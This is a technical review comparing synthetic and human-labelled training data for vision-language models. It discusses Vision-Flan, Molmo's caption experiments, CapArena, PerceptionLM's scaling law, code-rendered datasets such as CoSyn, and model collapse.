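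The number of tasks mattered much more. With only ten tasks, human-labelled data gave a lower MME score than examples generated by GPT-4. So human labels don't guarantee a better model, and much of Vision-Flan's advantage may come from the variety of its tasks.

The ten-task score of 723.9 is odd, however, because it is below the untuned model's 936.3 and even below the 750 expected from random guessing. A model that always answers yes gets one of the two questions about each image right and never both, which gives it 50 points per subtask, or 500 for perception. A score below chance therefore suggests a bad answering habit, such as a bias towards yes or replies that are neither yes nor no. Scores on MMBench, which has no yes/no questions, barely changed between 10 and 187 tasks at 100,000 examples. Format may therefore also explain some of the benefit of task diversity on MME, as well as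 the original LLaVA's low score. Liu and colleagues note in the LLaVA-1.5 paper that the original model tended to answer yes because its training data had few yes/no questions. The original LLaVA paper focused on everyday requests, not on academic tests of this kind.

New tasks helped even when they required no new labels. Without the 65 tasks that the annotators had derived from existing ones, Base's MME score fell from 1537.8 to 1379.8, and its MMBench score fell from 69.8 to 67.3. In principle, a model could write such tasks too.

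Vision-Flan's tasks also resemble the tests. Like MME, they include questions about colour, number, position, scenes and celebrities. In one example from the paper, LLaVA-1.5 described a painting as a gold-toned picture of a couple embracing, while Vision-Flan Chat identified it as *The Kiss* by Gustav Klimt. Vision-Flan has tasks on recognising artists and styles, so Vision-Flan Chat was trained to give this kind of answer. Its answer is more useful to someone asking about the painting, but the improvement comes from what the data covers and doesn't show that human labels are inherently better.

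### The same claim about text-only models

To support their conclusion, Xu and colleagues cite an earlier result from language models. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models on ChatGPT's outputs, mostly conversations that users had posted online. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the resulting answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The models had picked up ChatGPT's style. For instance, when ChatGPT answered with a list, the best-trained imitator did so 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the same model before imitation training.

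Fine-tuning on outputs from OpenAI's models lowered the score of Meta's 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, from 20 to 15. The researchers thought fine-tuning mostly helps a model draw on knowledge it already has, and warned that VLMs trained on such outputs were likely to have the same weakness.

But a second result in the paper fits the broad claim less well. The team asked ChatGPT to write 6,000 questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, starting from ten real ones. Training on these raised LLaMA's score from 20 to 27, close to ChatGPT's 31. Both experiments trained on ChatGPT's output, so the difference lay in whether the data matched the test.

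Even this isn't clear evidence of added knowledge. The test accepts only answers that exactly match the reference, so a model can score higher just by learning to be brief, or lower by becoming chatty. Gudibande and colleagues suspected that conversational training data conflicted with the tests. In *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) found no consensus on whether such training improved anything beyond how answers read. They thought synthetic data would plausibly become more effective over time.

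### Teachers with access to the image

Xu and colleagues tested only data from a GPT-4 that worked from text, and left data from GPT-4V to future work. *To See is to Believe* supplies part of the missing evidence. Its swap of LLaVA-Instruct for GPT-4V's conversations in LLaVA-1.5's training data had these results:

| Test | 7B, LLaVA-Instruct | 7B, GPT-4V data | 13B, LLaVA-Instruct | 13B, GPT-4V data |
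|---|---|---|---|---|
| MME | 1510.7 | 1472.9 | 1531.3 | 1572.0 |
| MMBench | 64.3 | 67.1 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| LLaVA-Bench | 63.4 | 70.4 | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| MM-Vet | 30.5 | 34.6 | 35.4 | 40.2 |

This comparison shows that the quality of synthetic data affects more than surface style, because MM-Vet scores for correctness rose by 4 to 5 points at both model sizes. Results on the tests with fixed answers were less consistent. MME scores rose for the larger model and fell for the smaller one, while MMBench scores improved by 2.8 points for the smaller model and hardly at all for the larger. Both sets are synthetic, so the results don't show how synthetic data compares with human-written data.

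Differences this small may be partly noise. In *20/20 Vision Language Models* (2026), a study by the data-curation company DatologyAI, the baseline VLM's scores for individual abilities had a standard deviation of about 2.5 points across training runs that differed only in random seed. Judges' scores vary too. The same 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 scores 72.5 on LLaVA-Bench in its own paper and 70.7 in this one.

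Chen and colleagues came closer to comparing people with a model, by having GPT-4V write new answers to Vision-Flan's own questions. They first checked 100 of them by hand:

| Source of the answer | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Vision-Flan's human labels | 88 |
| GPT-4V, after first describing the image | 84 |
| GPT-4V, answering directly | 78 |

The four-item gap between the human labels and GPT-4V's better method could easily be due to chance. By this measure, a 2024 teacher model with access to the image was nearly as accurate as the human labels, and its answers also included evidence and reasoning.

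Adding these answers to the training data of two small VLMs, along with new captions and further questions from GPT-4V, improved their results on all five tests that Chen and colleagues used, including MMVP, a test of basic perception. The models also trained on more examples than before, so part of the improvement may come from the amount of data.

ALLaVA-Phi2 had mixed results against TinyLLaVA, which uses the same language model. It scored higher on a test of free-form answers judged by GPT-4V (43.6 against 29.8), but lower on MME (1316.2 against 1465.5) and on questions about text in images (49.5 against 60.3). The two models differ in more than their instruction data, but as with Vision-Flan, long synthetic answers seemed to help most on tests where a judge reads long answers.

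Better evidence of added ability comes from ShareGPT4V, a set of detailed captions from GPT-4V. Zhang and colleagues cite it as a case where synthetic captions directly benefited both pre-training and instruction tuning. In results collected by Chen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter ShareGPT4V model scores 68.8 on MMBench, compared with 64.3 for LLaVA-1.5, and the larger version scores 71.2, compared with 67.7. MMBench is a multiple-choice test, so better-worded answers cannot explain the higher scores. Some of the gain may come from the change in pre-training, though, so these results do not show what synthetic instruction data would have done alone.

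### After Vision-Flan

Format and ability are harder to separate for questions that need reasoning. A model that writes out intermediate steps can sometimes solve a problem that it would get wrong if it answered in one word, so changing the form of its answers can make it more accurate. *Reflective Instruction Tuning* (2024) added machine-written explanations of why answers were right or wrong to LLaVA's training data, and the resulting models did better on MME and MMBench. *MAmmoTH-VL* (2024) used open models to rewrite short answers from academic datasets as detailed ones with reasoning. The human answers guided the rewriting, so the data combined human knowledge with a model's wording and avoided the brevity that held back Vision-Flan Base.

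Synthetic data need not be narrow either. *Decouple to Generalize* (2025) found that model-written questions covered a wider range of designs than another project's manually annotated questions, although both sets used similar diagrams and charts. That work used reinforcement learning, and variety of wording isn't the same as Vision-Flan's variety of tasks. Still, LLaVA-Instruct's restriction to three types of example is not inherent to machine-written data. *Towards Self-Refinement of Vision-Language Models with Triangular Consistency* (2025) tested filtered synthetic data by type and found that each type brought its own improvements, with captions contributing most overall. If the data taught only a style of answering, its subject matter should have made less difference.

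The models in these comparisons are also dated. Vision-Flan Base led its rivals with 69.8 on MMBench, while *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) reports 84.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model trained on 22 million instruction examples. Vision-Flan is still used as training data; *Data-DPO* (2026), for instance, uses a version with about 186,000 examples. But a gap between two 2023 datasets on a weak model may not persist on a strong one, which starts with more of the abilities that the labels once supplied.

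DatologyAI's 2026 study tested how much changing the training data affects a model when architecture and computing power stay fixed. Its baseline was 10 million single-image examples from MAmmoTH-VL. The company removed duplicates and poor examples, changed the balance of the mixture and added synthetic data, some of it aimed at particular skills. A 2-billion-parameter model improved by an average of 11.7 percentage points across 20 tests.

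The average gain was 15.4 points on the 11 tests whose formats had guided the choice of data, and 7.2 points on the nine others. Most of the 15.4-point gain came from tests of locating objects in images, and the average gain on the other seven was 4.8 points. The model also improved by about 3 points on BLINK, which requires comparing several images, although every training example had only one image. Learning the expected format can't easily explain that improvement. However, the study changed the filtering, the mixture and the synthetic data together, so the results don't show how much of the improvement came from the machine-written examples.

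## On the same images, are human descriptions better than a strong model's?

In 2024 Deitke and colleagues varied the source of the captions in a VLM's training data while keeping the images the same. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Molmo on the 712,000 images in PixMo's caption set, using people's spoken descriptions and captions that a language model had written from them. They then trained another model on captions of the same images by GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

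| Text for the 712,000 images | Caption score | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Raw transcripts of speech | 45.2 | 76.4 |
| Transcripts tidied by a language model | 53.0 | 76.5 |
| Both (the standard Molmo) | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o's captions | 52.9 | 77.5 |

The human data gave a slightly better caption score, and GPT-4o's captions gave a slightly better benchmark average. Human raters preferred the model trained on GPT-4o's captions in 55% of the comparisons that had a winner. The standard Molmo was trained on two kinds of text for each image, while GPT-4o supplied only captions. GPT-4o's captions matched the tidied transcripts alone on the caption score and scored one point higher on the benchmarks.

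### How the caption score works

The caption score is an F1 score. The researchers picked about 1,500 images that weren't in the training data and had up to six people describe each one aloud. GPT-4o splits the model's caption into separate statements and does the same with the transcripts. Recall is the share of the speakers' statements that have a match in the caption. Precision is the share of the caption's statements that GPT-4o judges to be consistent with the transcripts. After averaging each over all the images, the score is

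$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. Suppose a caption makes 20 statements, 16 of them consistent with the transcripts, and covers 20 of the 50 things that the speakers mentioned. Precision is 0.8, recall is 0.4, and F1 is 0.53, or 53 on the scale in the table. A caption can therefore be mostly true and still score in the fifties because it leaves a lot out.

The score probably favours the human data a little. Its reference descriptions are transcripts of human speech, collected much like PixMo's captions, so they mention the kinds of things PixMo's speakers were asked to mention. A true detail that no speaker mentioned doesn't raise recall and may lower precision. GPT-4o is also the judge, which could help the model trained on its captions, although stylistic preferences matter less when matching facts than when grading answers. Deitke and colleagues acknowledge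 that the judge makes mistakes and that the transcripts are incomplete.

### What such small differences can show

The benchmark average barely depends on the captions. Without any PixMo captions it was 74.9, two points below the standard model's. Doubling the number of captioned images from 178,000 to 356,000 lowered it from 76.3 to 76.2, and doubling the number again raised it to 76.9. So a lead of 0.6 points for GPT-4o's captions is about as large as the gain from the second doubling of the human data, which is itself hard to tell from noise.

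DatologyAI found a standard deviation of about 2.5 points between training runs, which gives a rough idea of the noise. If Molmo's 11 benchmarks varied as much, and independently of each other, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. Two runs on identical data would then often differ by more than 0.6 points.

The caption score is more sensitive to the captions. Doubling the number of images from 356,000 to 712,000 raised it by 1.5 points, while changing how quickly the learning rate rose at the start of training moved it by 0.4. The human data's 1.2-point lead may therefore be real, but nearly all of it comes from using both transcripts and captions.

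The 55% preference could also be due to chance. Raters saw an image, a question and two anonymous answers, and could pick one, call it a tie or say they didn't know. Each pair of models answered the same 500 questions, 50 in each of ten categories such as counting, charts and creative writing. In the two comparisons for which the paper reports ties, ties made up 50% and 60% of outcomes. If the GPT-4o comparison was similar, it had roughly 200 to 240 decided cases, and the 95% confidence interval is about 48% to 62%.

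The two models' Elo scores, which include their results against all the other models in the study, were almost the same, at 1018 with GPT-4o's captions and 1014 with the human ones. The experiment makes a large advantage for either source unlikely, at least for this model and these images, but it can't show which was slightly better.

### The choice of images

Synthetic captions did much worse when the images changed too. Deitke and colleagues also trained Molmo on 158,000 images from ShareGPT4V and a companion set, both with captions from OpenAI's models:

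| Caption data | Images | Caption score | Average of 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PixMo captions | 0 | not given | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT4V and companion set | 158,000 | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| PixMo, human | 89,000 | 49.6 | 75.5 |
| PixMo, human | 178,000 | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo, GPT-4o | 712,000 | 52.9 | 77.5 |

GPT-4o's captions did well on PixMo's images (last row), which is evidence against concluding from the second and fourth rows that human captions are far better than synthetic ones. Dataset size explains only a little of the 16.6-point gap in caption score between the two synthetic sets. With human captions, going from 178,000 images to 712,000 added only 2.5 points.

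Deitke and colleagues think the likely reasons are PixMo's more diverse images and improvements in GPT-4o's captioning. PixMo's images cover about 70 topics, including street signs, memes, drawings, websites and blurry photos. They did not have people describe the ShareGPT4V images or use an older model to caption PixMo's, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

Some of the gap also comes from the caption test, whose images cover categories chosen much as PixMo's were. This puts a model trained on other images at a disadvantage, so the researchers left the ShareGPT4V run out of their analysis of how caption scores relate to benchmark results, which found a correlation of 0.82 across 22 other experiments. The benchmark average is less open to this objection, since ten of its 11 tests are widely used datasets outside PixMo, and there too the ShareGPT4V data did no better than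 having no PixMo captions. A developer with a good captioning model may gain more from choosing better images than from paying people to describe them.

### Where benchmarks and people disagree

The same study changed other parts of the training data and had people rate some of the resulting models. The win rates here are against the standard Molmo and leave out ties:

| Change to the standard Molmo | Average of 11 benchmarks | Win rate |
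|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's captions | 77.5 | 55% |
| Without questions and answers that a language model wrote from captions | 77.0 | 50% |
| Without the questions that people wrote | 76.8 | 40% |
| Without PixMo's captions | 74.9 | 35% |
| Instruction tuning on academic datasets only | 72.5 | 17% |

Removing the 162,000 examples with human-written questions changed the benchmark average by 0.1 points, but the model then lost 60% of the raters' comparisons, excluding ties. Most of the benchmarks use questions answered with a word, a number or a letter, so they don't measure whether an answer to an open question is useful, which is what the raters judged.

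Removing the 214,000 question-answer pairs that a language model had written from captions did not change the raters' judgments. Human questions may be worth more than synthetic ones, because people ask about things that a language model working from a caption would miss. But workers from the same pool wrote the training and test questions, so the human set was closer to the test, which could also explain its advantage. Human wording can't explain it, because a language model drafted the answers in that set.

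A model tuned only on the academic datasets, whose answers are usually very short, won 8.4% of all its comparisons and lost 41.1%, which is a win rate of 17% when ties are excluded. Adding these datasets to the other data did help, since the win rate without them was 42%. The 17% may be partly due to the tag, such as "vqa2:", that the researchers put before each academic question so that the model would give terse answers only when it saw the tag. The raters' questions had no tags, so the model tuned only on academic data hadn't been tuned on prompts like them.

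Benchmarks and human raters also disagree about finished models. In a larger study with about 870 raters and 325,000 ratings, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL had a higher benchmark average than GPT-4o (79.4 against 78.5), but raters ranked it 12th of 27 models and GPT-4o first. Molmo-72B had the highest benchmark average, 81.2, and raters ranked it second, two Elo points behind GPT-4o. Its training data included no text from other VLMs, so a model could reach that level in 2024 without copying a proprietary VLM.

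But the ranking depends on who asks the questions. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare models using their own prompts, Molmo-72B scored 1115 and the same version of GPT-4o scored 1213. Deitke and colleagues suggest that their own test had many questions about counting and describing images, which are Molmo's strengths.

### How far the test was human against machine

In the main experiment, a language model had already tidied the "human" captions, so the comparison is between human observations in a language model's prose and a VLM's observations in its own prose. The tidying affected the caption score far more than the choice between people and GPT-4o did. Raw transcripts gave 45.2 and tidied ones 53.0. The paper doesn't explain the difference, but it may be that a single speaker rambles and leaves things out, while many of the tidied captions merge what three speakers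 noticed. Raw and tidied captions gave practically the same benchmark averages, 76.4 and 76.5.

The Molmo comparison also concerns captions more than dialogue. The captions are used mainly in Molmo's first training stage. In the second, the model learned to answer questions from data that still relied heavily on people, including human-written questions and millions of points that people had clicked. A language model wrote some of the other questions from human captions. A model trained on GPT-4o's captions and then tuned on purely synthetic dialogue might have performed differently. The nearest test of answers is the small check in the previous section, where GPT-4V's answers to Vision-Flan's questions were almost as accurate as the human labels.

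### Comparing the descriptions themselves

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CapArena*, compared human and machine descriptions directly, without training a model on either. They used photos of everyday scenes from DOCCI, a dataset that pairs each photo with a long, careful human description, and had 14 VLMs describe the same photos. Graduate students then chose the better of two anonymous descriptions, following guidelines to penalise invented objects heavily and not to reward length. They made 6,522 judgements between October 2024 and February 2025, averaging over two minutes each. When two students judged the same pair, they agreed 78% of the time.

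GPT-4o's descriptions were as good as the human ones or better. Most open models did worse than people, including Meta's Llama 3.2 with 90 billion parameters, although the much smaller InternVL2-26B did well. The near tie in Molmo's experiment therefore applies to a strong captioner, and many of the open models available at the time would have been a worse substitute for people.

People and models also tended to make different mistakes. The human descriptions left things out. For example, GPT-4o's description of a yacht at a dock mentions a poster in a window behind it, but the human description doesn't. Even strong models made errors on unusual scenes, where they described what one would expect to see. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attributed a raised paw to the cat in the middle of a photo, but the paw belonged to a second cat that was mostly out of view. Gemini 1.5 Pro read a clock showing about 1:07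 as 1:53. An omission is usually less harmful in training data, because the model learns nothing false from it. A preference vote combines both kinds of mistake into one result, so human and model descriptions could score evenly and still teach different things.

People whose job was to describe photos wrote these careful descriptions. Captions that people write for other reasons can be much less informative. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) compares synthetic captions with user-written ones as training data for models that match text to images and videos. The synthetic captions significantly improved retrieval but lowered accuracy at classifying videos. The researchers suspected that the cause was repetitive phrasing, which they found in about 3% of the video captions, and had a small language model rewrite them.

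### Molmo2

Clark and colleagues applied the approach to video in January 2026. Their 8-billion-parameter Molmo2 averaged 63.1 on 15 video tests, compared with 59.5 for the similarly sized Qwen3-VL and 70.6 for GPT-5. On single images, it averaged 81.7 on the 11 benchmarks used for the first Molmo, just ahead of Qwen3-VL's 81.2. It scored far lower than Qwen3-VL on the reasoning tests among them, with 53.0 against 69.6 on MMMU. The team thinks this may be due to a lack of training data for reasoning about images. In human comparisons of 21 models, Molmo2 ranked fifth, close to Qwen3-VL and ahead of GPT-5. Newer proprietary models have since appeared, so these rankings show what was possible at the time without distilling a proprietary VLM.

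Caption scores may also be a poor guide to which captions people prefer. Molmo2's caption test works much like the first Molmo's, with reference captions collected in a similar way to the model's training captions. Molmo2 scored 43.2 on it and Qwen3-VL 26.7, but raters preferred Qwen3-VL's captions, giving it an Elo score of 1105 against Molmo2's 1049. Gemini 3 Pro scored 36.0 on the test and came third with the raters. The captioning ratings cover just 51 videos, so the exact order is uncertain. Still, raters commented that Molmo2's captions sometimes ended in repetition or nonsense, which the test score evidently didn't penalise enough.

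Adding the project's own data to older human labels clearly improved results. In a smaller experiment with 4-billion-parameter models, a model trained only on academic video datasets averaged 62.9 on question-answering tests and scored 5.0 on captioning. Adding the new captions raised these scores to 65.3 and 38.4. This doesn't show that the captions had to come from people, because the team didn't train a matching model on a proprietary model's captions of the same videos.

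Another of their experiments did keep the videos the same. It compared captions based only on what people said with captions that also included details from an earlier Molmo's descriptions of single frames:

| Captions used for training | Recall | Precision | Caption score |
|---|---|---|---|
| From human speech only | 13.3 | 66.7 | 22.1 |
| Human speech merged with Molmo's frame captions | 25.4 | 59.5 | 35.5 |

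The machine-written details nearly doubled recall but lowered precision by seven points. Accuracy may have fallen by less than that, because true details counted as errors if no annotator had mentioned them. People narrating a video can't mention everything in it, and a model that captions one frame at a time can add what they leave out. That model was itself trained on PixMo's human captions.

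## Where does more synthetic data keep helping, and where are human labels still needed?

Molmo performed about as well when trained on a strong model's captions as on people's descriptions of the same photos. Synthetic data works less well for some other tasks. As Cho and colleagues trained PerceptionLM on their 66.1 million synthetic examples, errors fell steadily on documents and everyday video but barely fell on questions about fine movements or exact timing. They then built 2.8 million human-labelled video examples to fill that gap.

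### PerceptionLM's scaling law

The scaling study combined the synthetic examples with 6.5 million human-labelled ones from public datasets, which made up about 9% of the mixture. It used language models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and also varied the size of the image encoder, the image resolution and the number of video frames. The team tested each model after every two million examples, took the best results at each level of computing, and fitted a curve to them:

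$$\text{Err} = (\beta \times \text{FLOP})^{\alpha}$$

Here Err is the average error on a group of tests, FLOP is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. $\alpha$ is negative, and the more negative it is, the faster the error falls as computing grows. Multiplying the computing by $r$ multiplies the error by $r^{\alpha}$, whatever $\beta$ is, so halving the error takes $2^{-1/\alpha}$ times as much computing.

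| Type of test | $\alpha$ | Error left after 10 times the computing | Computing needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in images | -0.20 | 63% | 32 times |
| General video | -0.15 | 71% | about 100 times |
| Natural images | -0.11 | 78% | about 550 times |
| Hard video tasks | -0.03 | 93% | about 10 billion times |

With ten times as much compute, an error rate of 30% would fall to about 21% on general video questions, such as "what is happening in this video?", but only to 28% on the hard video tasks. The hard tasks consist of seven tests, which cover details of how people do things, when an event happens, and what happens in long videos.

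Cho and colleagues suggest that synthetic data works well for charts and documents because reading them resembles translation, with pixels that correspond directly to text. Synthetic data improved scores on each of these tests by more than ten points at every model size, with no sign of levelling off. However, the baseline trained on far less data, only 4 million human-labelled examples. Nearly half of the synthetic examples were about charts and documents, which may also help explain why scores rose so steeply.

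### Why extrapolating is unsafe

The law relates error to compute, which grows with the amount of data but also with the size of the language model and the number of frames it is fed. Replacing the 300-million-parameter encoder with one of 2 billion parameters changed the exponent for general video from -0.15 to -0.19 on the same data. The law therefore can't predict what ten times more synthetic examples would do for a given model.

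The figure of 10 billion is also very sensitive to rounding. An exponent published as -0.03 could be between -0.025 and -0.035, so halving the error could take from 400 million to a trillion times the computing. No developer could afford even the smaller increase, so the practical conclusion is the same. The formula also lets error keep falling toward zero, although mistakes in the answer key alone would keep a real test score below 100%.

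Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, studied synthetic data more directly, though only for text. They kept each model fixed and trained it on growing amounts of machine-written mathematics, up to 7.4 million examples, or 4.5 billion tokens. An ordinary power law fitted the results poorly, even with a minimum error included. This version worked better:

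$$L(D) = \frac{B}{D_l + D^{\beta}} + E$$

$L$ is the error rate, $D$ is the number of synthetic tokens, $E$ is the error that remains however much data the model gets, and $D_l$ represents what the model learned in pre-training. $B$ and $\beta$ set the size and speed of the improvement. On this curve, gains begin to shrink after about 300 billion tokens.

That is over 60 times more data than they used, and their projections show the risk of extrapolating that far. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.3% on a mathematics test after 4.5 billion tokens, and the 3-billion-parameter model scored 60.0%. At a trillion tokens, the projected scores are 82.6% for the larger model and 83.1% for the smaller one. It would be surprising if a smaller model from a closely related family overtook the larger one on the same data, so small errors in the fit probably grew over the long extrapolation.

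The slope on hard video may also be flat because the models saw too few frames, not only because the labels were poor. In the main training stage that the scaling study followed, the team reduced each video to one frame per second, then gave the models at most 16 of those frames. These can miss a quick hand movement or most of an hour-long video, and better labels can't teach a model to recognise something that its input doesn't show.

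### What human-labelled video added

Cho and colleagues suspected that the missing knowledge was absent from both their synthetic and human training data. A pipeline that starts from captions can't generate questions about details that its captioning models leave out.

The larger of the new data's two parts is the set of 2.4 million machine-written questions whose draft answers people checked. The questions cover more than 780,000 clips of activities such as cooking, carpentry and bike repair, and ask about details such as the direction of a movement, the number of repetitions or the position of a hand. One test question of this kind asks whether someone is painting vertically or horizontally.

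People wrote more of the second part. Annotators picked objects whose movement changed noticeably and corrected the outlines that software had drawn around them throughout the video. Other annotators then described what each object did and when. Their 194,000 captions became 476,000 training examples, because the same caption can serve several tasks, such as describing a marked object during a given interval or finding the interval from the description.

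To measure what the data added, the team trained versions of its 3-billion-parameter model that also used 4 million examples from existing datasets:

| Tests | Neither | With synthetic data | With synthetic and new human-labelled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own test of fine activity details | 39.7 | 49.8 | 63.6 |
| Own test with smart-glasses video | 34.4 | 35.9 | 44.0 |
| Own tests of describing and timing events | 6.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
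| Five other fine-grained video tests | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.2 |
| General video questions | 67.5 | 73.2 | 74.6 |
| Images with text | 76.0 | 84.0 | 83.7 |
| Average of all 11 categories | 48.5 | 54.3 | 61.2 |

The new data raised the overall average by 6.9 points, but about two thirds of that came from the project's own tests (the first three rows). Two of those rows use questions or captions from the same pipelines as the training data, so the model had been trained on exactly these tasks. The smart-glasses test, where the score rose by 8.1 points, is better evidence of general improvement because people recorded its videos separately and none of its questions were in the training data. Scores also rose by 8.2 points in a category on space and time, which includes an outside test of finding when an event happens.

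On the five other fine-grained tests, the human-labelled data added only 1.4 points, while the synthetic data had added 6.6. This seems to conflict with Cho and colleagues' statement that the synthetic approach "has run out of steam", but both could be true if the first few million synthetic examples brought most of the benefit and later ones added little. Some of the changes may also be noise. Adding both human-labelled sets improved image captioning by 8.3 points, although one set alone had raised it by 1.6 points and the other had lowered it by 1.9.

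The comparison doesn't include a model trained on the machine's draft answers without human checks, so it doesn't separate the effect of the human corrections from the effect of asking more detailed questions about suitable clips. Indirect evidence suggests that the corrections mattered. On the project's test of fine activity details, people scored 90.9 and GPT-4o scored 61.2. A model at that level would have put many wrong answers into the training data if people hadn't corrected them.

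Teacher models have since improved, but such tasks have remained difficult. On TOMATO, one of the seven hard video tests, Clark and colleagues list scores of 33.2 for the 8-billion-parameter PerceptionLM, 39.6 for their own Molmo2 of the same size, and 53.0 for GPT-5. OpenAI hasn't disclosed GPT-5's training data, so we can't infer much from its lead about what kind of labels the task needs.

Molmo2 also shows how much depends on labels made for the task. Clark and colleagues converted object tracks from older datasets into 49,000 pointing and counting examples. A model trained on these scored 9.0 on Molmo2's own video-counting test, while one trained on new examples that people labelled by clicking scored 34.3. That test was made by the same process as the human-labelled examples, which favours the second model. On a counting test built from older tracks, however, the second model scored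 60.0, slightly below the first model's 61.6. The human-labelled set was also much larger and included actions and events as well as objects.

### Images drawn by code

Deitke and colleagues used code to draw the images for two of Molmo's datasets, so they needed almost no human labelling. For PixMo-Docs, a language model wrote code for 255,000 charts, tables, diagrams and other documents, then wrote 2.3 million question-answer pairs from that code alone, without the images. For PixMo-Clocks, a program produced 826,000 examples by setting watch faces to random times, using about 50 watch bodies and 160,000 faces.

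Removing PixMo-Docs lowered Molmo's average on 11 benchmarks from 76.9 to 75.8. Most of those benchmarks have little to do with documents, so the effect on the relevant ones was probably larger. If only the four that rely most on reading text were affected, their scores fell by about three points each on average. Removing PixMo-Clocks left the 11-benchmark average at 76.9, but that average is a poor measure of whether a model can tell the time.

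A separate test used real clocks from two photo collections and the film *The Clock*. The 7-billion-parameter Molmo read 68.2% of them correctly, compared with 9.1% for the best of the other general-purpose VLMs, all from 2024 or earlier, and 78.9% for a model built only for reading clocks. Molmo's training clocks were all drawn on plain backgrounds, so the skill carried over to quite different pictures. Deitke and colleagues think adding real clock photos might close the remaining gap.

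Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Text-Rich Image Understanding via Code-Guided Synthetic Multimodal Data Generation*, extended the method in a system called CoSyn. It starts from a short request, such as one for book covers, and works in four steps. A language model picks a topic, fills in the content, writes code that draws the image, and writes questions and answers from the code. In symbols:

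$$P(I, T \mid q) = P_{\text{LM}}(C \mid q)\; P(I \mid C)\; P_{\text{LM}}(T \mid C)$$

Here $q$ is the request, $C$ the code, $I$ the image and $T$ the text of the questions and answers. The image and text come from the same code, so they agree as long as the language model reads the code correctly. But the model could miscalculate an average, or generate a question about a label that another part of the chart covers. This risk doesn't arise with a clock, because the program sets the time itself.

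Language models tend to repeat themselves when they write many examples from the same prompt. CoSyn therefore includes a one-line description of a person, drawn from a list of 200,000, in each request for a topic. For a book cover, the description of a science-fiction novelist who likes alien worlds led to a novel about extraterrestrial plants and animals. The resulting dataset has 400,000 images in nine categories, including sheet music, circuit diagrams and chemical structures.

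Yang and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on the training sets of the benchmarks they used. Adding about a million images from other academic datasets raised its average score by 1.4 points, while adding the 400,000 synthetic images raised it by 3.6. Their best model averaged 80.9 on seven tests of images with text, compared with 77.0 for Meta's 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

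The synthetic data helped most with questions that people had written. On ChartQA, a test about charts, it raised accuracy on human-written questions from 70.4% to 79.1%, but on machine-written ones only from 92.2% to 93.4%. The gains differed because an older language model had written 73.9% of the questions in ChartQA's own training set, using a narrow range of patterns that the VLM had learned too closely. The more varied synthetic data made up for this narrowness, which fits Vision-Flan's finding that the number of tasks matters more than the number of examples.

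Code can also replace some of the clicking that people do for pointing data. CoSyn has a language model edit the code so that it draws a coloured dot on the right answer, and software then reads off the dot's position. Yang and colleagues tested this on ScreenSpot, where a model has to click on the right part of a screenshot:

| Pointing data used for training | Images | Click accuracy |
|---|---|---|
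| CoSyn, from code | 65,000 | 68.0% |
| PixMo, by people | 155,000 | 68.5% |
| Both | 220,000 | 74.9% |

CoSyn's synthetic set did as well as PixMo's human-labelled one with less than half as many images. But the synthetic set was probably closer to the test, because its images look more like screens and documents, while the human-labelled set covers many kinds of objects and scenes. CoSyn's data worked better for text on phone screens (90.8% against 84.2%) and PixMo's for text on desktop screens (88.1% against 78.4%), which may be why combining them worked better than using either alone.

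Rendering images from code is also a quick way to cover a neglected subject. Yang and colleagues tuned a model on only 7,000 synthetic nutrition labels, and it answered questions about photos of real labels better than most open VLMs, some of which had trained on millions of images. The test has 100 questions, so small differences in scores mean little. Yang and colleagues add that specialised subjects still require people who know them, that rendered images may lack some of the complexity of real ones, and that their dataset is only in English. For Molmo2, Clark and colleagues replaced PixMo-Docs with CoSyn's data but kept collecting human labels for video.

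### Repeated training on a model's own output

With code, the correct answer comes from outside the VLM. If a VLM captions photos and then trains on its own captions, nothing outside it corrects the mistakes, and repeating the process can make them worse. Researchers call the resulting decline model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how common and easily learned patterns usually take up more of the data in each round, while rare and complex ones fade and diversity falls. Sampling settings that make a model pick its most probable words speed this up by removing rare content from the new training data.

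*A Tale of Tails* (2024) reviews early evidence, mostly from models that produce only text or only images. One study it covers concluded that either the quality or the variety of the output must decline without enough fresh real data in every generation. In another, the image generator Stable Diffusion collapsed after repeated retraining on faces it had generated, even when the researchers mixed as little as 3% synthetic data into the original training set.

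In *Multi-modal Synthetic Data Training and Model Collapse*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2025) had a VLM, BLIP-2, caption the same 1,000 COCO photos repeatedly over ten rounds, training it on its own captions between rounds and adding no new human captions. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many short word sequences a caption shares with human captions, on a scale from 0 to 1.

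| Training data in each round | BLEU-4 after ten rounds |
|---|---|
| The model's latest captions | 0.017 |
| Captions from the original model | 0.039 |
| The latest captions, plus captions from a second, unchanging VLM | 0.071 |
| The latest captions, with new images that an unchanging generator drew from them | 0.032 |
| The same, but with the generator also retrained each round | 0.009 |

Text-only models usually end up with a smaller vocabulary as they decline, but this vision-language model used about 200 more distinct tokens than a model trained on COCO's human captions, and about 100 more than one trained only on captions from the original BLIP-2. Its captions also became more varied, but their grammar broke down. Hu and colleagues think the variety of the photos carried over into the text. Stable Diffusion, which they tested in the same way, lost variety about four times as fast as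 when it trained on real images, and background details disappeared from its pictures.

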